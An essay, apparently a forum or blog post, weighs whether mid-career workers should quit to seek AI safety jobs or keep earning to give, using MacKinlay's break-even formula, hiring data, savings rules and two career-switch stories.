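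Celeste's blog post *have we forgotten about earning to give* (2026) argues that earning to give should be the normal choice for anyone who is not "a genius or a saint". Her example is a technology worker in London who spends about 45,000 a year. On take-home pay of 55,000 she can donate 10,000, and on 100,000 she can donate 55,000. Once she has covered her living costs, she can donate every further rise, so getting better at her job quickly increases how much she can give. But in a footnote, Celeste calls AI safety "kind of an exception", because it needs very good people and money can't simply solve that. Her argument is therefore much weaker for people choosing between funding AI safety and working in it.

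Lydia Nottingham replied that Anthropic's staff would soon have billions to give, perhaps more than anyone knows how to spend well. She expects AI to replace the London worker within about two to six years, which would limit the worker's lifetime donations to between $100,000 and $300,000. Nottingham would rather the worker make bigger bets or prepare for the change. In the comments, Celeste found the points about Anthropic's money and AI safety work convincing, but not the prediction that the job would disappear so soon. She added that the worker could donate to AI safety.

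The prediction that AI will soon replace software engineers is a weaker argument for quitting than it looks. AI that can replace an engineer can probably do much of a junior safety researcher's work too, so both careers would be short. The prediction does count against the plan to build up a high salary first and donate later.

Nottingham suggests that people can do more good by creating a useful job, or by making an existing one useful, than by taking a post that someone else would have filled. Her example is an academic who takes a position that would otherwise have achieved little and uses it for important research. That person displaces no one from a safety organisation and uses none of the field's money. Few jobs allow so much freedom, but an academic who already has one may not have to choose between a salary and direct work.

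## What does quitting cost, and when is it worth the risk?

Someone who quits to look for a safety job loses pay at once and may never get an offer. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, Dan MacKinlay calculates how good the odds must be for such a search to be worthwhile. He first did the calculations for his own use, and he thinks the problem is worst for people in mid-career, who have the most to lose.

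### The break-even odds

In MacKinlay's model, a person loses c dollars for every year out of work and sends λ applications a year, each with the same chance p of an offer. If one succeeds, the new job is worth S dollars a year more than the old one, counting both income and the good the person does. Future gains lose value at a rate of δ a year, so with a δ of 0.25, a lasting gain of S dollars a year is worth four times S today, much as if the person expected it to last four years.

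A year of searching brings about λp offers, each worth S/δ, and costs c. The search breaks even when λpS/δ equals c, which gives the break-even probability:

p* = cδ / (λS)

The length of the search drops out, because a longer search raises the expected gain and the expected cost in the same proportion.

As an invented example, suppose Dana, an engineer, would lose $50,000 a year while searching, would send 20 applications a year, and uses a δ of 0.25. The job she wants does as much good each year as a $175,000 donation, but it pays $60,000 less than her present job, and she would have to stop donating $15,000 a year. S is therefore $100,000, and p* is 0.6%. At that rate, sending ten applications in half a year would give her about a 6% chance of an offer. The search would still break even, because an offer would be worth $400,000.

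These figures assume that nobody else would have done the job. If the next-best applicant would have done half as much good, Dana adds only $87,500 a year, and subtracting her lost pay and donations leaves S at $12,500.

| Good the next-best applicant would have done | S | p* if Dana quits first | p* if she applies while employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Half as much | $12,500 | 5% | 0.5% |
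| 60% as much | −$5,000 | No odds are good enough | No odds are good enough |

The last row depends on how Dana values her own income. She would add $70,000 of good a year and stop donating $15,000, so the field would still gain $55,000. She comes out behind only because she counts her $60,000 pay cut in full. Someone who could live happily on the lower salary might reasonably take the job.

The last column assumes that applying while she keeps her present job costs Dana only $5,000 a year, perhaps in unpaid days off for interviews. At the same application rate, that cuts p* by a factor of ten. But she might manage only ten applications a year while working, in which case quitting would cost an extra $45,000 a year and let her send ten more. Even in the first row, quitting would then be the better choice only if each application had a little over a 1% chance of success. So 0.6% is too low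 a threshold for anyone who could apply without quitting.

### Can a field have too many applicants?

MacKinlay also asks how many people should try to switch to AI safety work. Each extra applicant might turn out to be the best, but most will fail, and those who donate will probably give less while they search for a job.

The right number depends on how much applicants differ in ability. If they differ only moderately, the person Dana displaces will be nearly as good as she is, however many people apply. If a few are vastly better than the rest, a larger pool is more likely to include one of them, and being chosen from a very large pool would be evidence that Dana is one. Nobody has measured which is true of AI safety.

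In one version of the model with very unequal talent, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people keep entering until there are more than 178,000. MacKinlay explains the gap by comparing the applicant's costs with the field's. His example engineer has reason to keep applying while an application's expected benefit exceeds $690, but the field loses the $18,000 she would have donated that year.

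That comparison is uneven because one figure covers a single application and the other covers a whole year. Over a six-month search, the engineer loses about $25,000 and the field loses $9,000 in donations. If she counts only the good that nobody else would have done, her reason to stop searching is stronger than the field's. Overcrowding is a more plausible concern when applicants ignore the people they would displace, as many probably do.

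MacKinlay concludes that a mid-career donor should normally keep donating unless they have strong, specific evidence that talent is extremely unequal and that they are near the top. He also suggests donating the money that an uncertain search would have cost. He calls the benefit guaranteed, but another funder might have paid for the same work. His advice is weaker still if money from Anthropic's staff makes small donations less useful.

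He acknowledges that his figures probably overstate an applicant's chances. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance at every job and the other half have no chance. The average is 5%, and ten independent applications at 5% each would produce at least one offer 40% of the time. But a randomly chosen person from this group would get an offer only 33% of the time, because those who fail once are likely to keep failing. Early rejections are therefore evidence that Dana's chances are below average, and she would rather have that evidence before she resigns.

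MacKinlay also leaves out risk aversion, so a parent who might miss mortgage payments needs better odds than p*. He assumes that people whose search fails can return to their old jobs, but if Dana needed another six months to find work, a failed search would cost her about twice as much.

### What the hiring figures suggest

Dana needs to know p to use the formula, but safety employers rarely publish the figures she could estimate it from. MacKinlay wants them to report how many people apply, reach an interview and get an offer for each kind of job. SPAR's published acceptance rates are useful for choosing a part-time program, but a manager with 15 years' experience can't use them to estimate the chance of getting a job.

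*New talent is coming to AI safety* is the best substitute. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. If every applicant were equally likely to get it, each would have about a 0.15% chance, a quarter of Dana's lowest break-even figure after quitting.

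But applicants don't all have the same chance, so a high rejection rate is a poor guide to a strong candidate's odds. Some recruiters met people who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready to advance. Someone in such a group might have a 5% chance of the job, enough for Dana to break even if the runner-up would have done half as much good.

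Jobs also stay empty for months, and some employers would rather leave one unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. Someone who fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty displaces nobody, so the first row of the table applies to them. This is a good reason for a well-qualified person to apply despite the competition, although applicants can seldom tell in advance which jobs would have stayed empty.

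One senior professional in the interviews went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. If Dana had quit with six months' savings and faced a process that long, she would have run out of money before hearing the result. At least three of the people interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article about the problem, so the interviews may leave out people who found work easily.

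Getting into the field through a training program has also become harder. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Some routes are much less crowded. A former METR employee once offered an interview, with the flight paid, to anyone who scored well on one of the tests METR gives to AI models, but nobody took up the offer. One critic pointed out that hardly anyone would have seen it, because it was posted on a Twitter account with 418 followers. Still, readers who follow the people they want to work with may find openings that never attract 670 applications.

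### If there is little time left

Some people want to quit because they think the danger is close. If a crisis were three years away, someone working ten hours a week for 50 weeks a year would put in 1,500 hours before it came, or about nine months of full-time work. Part-time progress may come too late on work that needs someone's full attention.

A short horizon also leaves less time to benefit from a new job. If Dana planned for only three years, δ would be about 0.33 and her first break-even figure would rise from 0.6% to 0.8%. An eight-month hiring process would take up more than a fifth of those three years.

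However, the same urgency could make each year of safety work more valuable. Suppose it doubles the value of both the job and her donations. Dana's pay cut stays the same, so S rises to $260,000 and p* falls to about 0.3%. Urgency is therefore a reason to quit only if it raises the value of the work enough to make up for the lost years. That is plausible for someone who could start a useful job next month, but much less so for someone who needs two years of study first.

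### How much money to save

Having more savings doesn't improve Dana's break-even odds, but it protects her from hardship and from having to take the first job she finds. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon (2018) reports advice from Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Critch advised people with enough savings to cover three years of living costs to quit and study AI full-time until they knew how to help.

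Critch meant enough savings for three comfortable years, but he expected people to take only six months to two years and stop before worries about money affected their thinking. His advice was for people who could already direct their own studies and had no plans of similar importance. He thought a day job left too few long, uninterrupted stretches for serious thought. In 2018 he expected major changes over about ten years. Part-time courses now cover some of what his readers had to work out alone, so the case for a long period of private study is weaker.

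A comment under *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends a rule that is easier to meet, which is to have savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond the time a person plans to use. A six-month search would therefore need savings for 12 to 18 months. The two rules agree for longer projects, because the same commenter recommends three years' savings for someone who wants to spend two years on safety work.

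For a household that spends $4,000 a month, the shorter rule requires $48,000 to $72,000 and Critch's requires $144,000. If Dana saved the $15,000 a year she now donates, she would reach $48,000 in a little over three years and $144,000 in almost ten. Someone who expects a crisis within three years can't follow either rule unless they already have substantial savings.

The commenters disagreed about whether it is better to save money to fund one's own work later or to donate it now. One argued that people with good judgment get far more done by funding their own work, because money loses effectiveness as it passes through several organisations. Another replied that work done now is worth more than work done years later, and that a grantmaker has at least checked the person who receives a grant. The second argument seems stronger for a reader who has never done safety work, since their judgment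 about what to work on is untested.

The post recommends unpaid work only to people with a sufficient financial safety net. In the replies, one person described others who felt pressure to quit even though it would have left their families short of money. Another advised anyone with dependants to focus on earning and then save or donate what they could.

### Two people who quit

Lucie Philippon left a software engineering job in 2023 and found work in AI policy three months later. The first project was mostly operations work for a high-level international event. Philippon had seen an internship advertised in a chat group but ignored it because it asked for a student with event-planning experience. A friend who ran CeSIA, a safety organisation where Philippon had volunteered, then contacted Philippon directly about the position.

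This is good evidence that a quick move is possible, and it fits Beard's three-month estimate. But Philippon had only just finished a degree, so the case is weaker evidence about a 45-year-old manager. The event work also ended after about 13 months, and Philippon was then looking for another project. If Dana's gain lasted only 13 months, her break-even probability would be about four times as high.

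A web developer quit their job in 2017 and spent a year studying machine learning, after checking the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. The developer then applied to OpenAI, a research group called Ought and perhaps two others. None made an offer, and the developer returned to web work exhausted and demoralised.

At only four applications a year, Dana would need a 3% chance with each one to break even, five times her original figure. One drawback of long private study is that it delays the applications that could show whether it is working. The developer now advises people to seek funding early and to return to paid work within four to six months unless somebody is excited by their work.

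Neither story shows what usually happens. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, another former developer whose switch failed tells readers to look for a survey of many people who have tried switching.

### Steps short of quitting

Dana can start by applying for a few jobs while she still has a salary. If several employers invite her to a later stage, that is better evidence about p than any general acceptance rate. If none replies, she will have spent some evenings on applications. Feedback is often poor, though, and many candidates never find out whether they lacked a skill or described their experience badly.

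She can also test her fit through a part-time program such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, or by offering specific help to people already working on a problem. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* draws on its writer's experience of seven discouraging months of applications. The writer then began asking projects what they needed, and found that reliable offers of free help were hard to refuse. One commenter without much financial security organised mentoring programs and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time while still applying for suitable jobs, and suggested spending roughly 80% of available time on projects and 20% on applications.

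Some funders pay people to change careers. MacKinlay cites Open Philanthropy's career transition grants and advises people who fail to get one not to quit. One refusal is weaker evidence against quitting than he implies, because the funder may have little money left or know little about the applicant's profession. Refusals from several funders and employers would be stronger evidence. A grant also moves the cost of a failed job search from the applicant to the funder, who could have spent the money on something else.

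Unpaid leave addresses the risk of losing the old job, though an employee should get the right to return in writing. Fortune (2026) lists employer-approved leave as one way people take long career breaks, and names cost, personal responsibilities and fear of being judged as common obstacles. Those who can't get months off might take a week or two at a time, as Raemon suggests, for work that needs more concentration than an evening allows.

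Reduced hours suit people who need a steady income. A four-day week typically costs about a fifth of a salary and frees 26 days in six months, a little more than a working month. In that time, someone still deciding whether to quit can finish a serious project and apply for several jobs.
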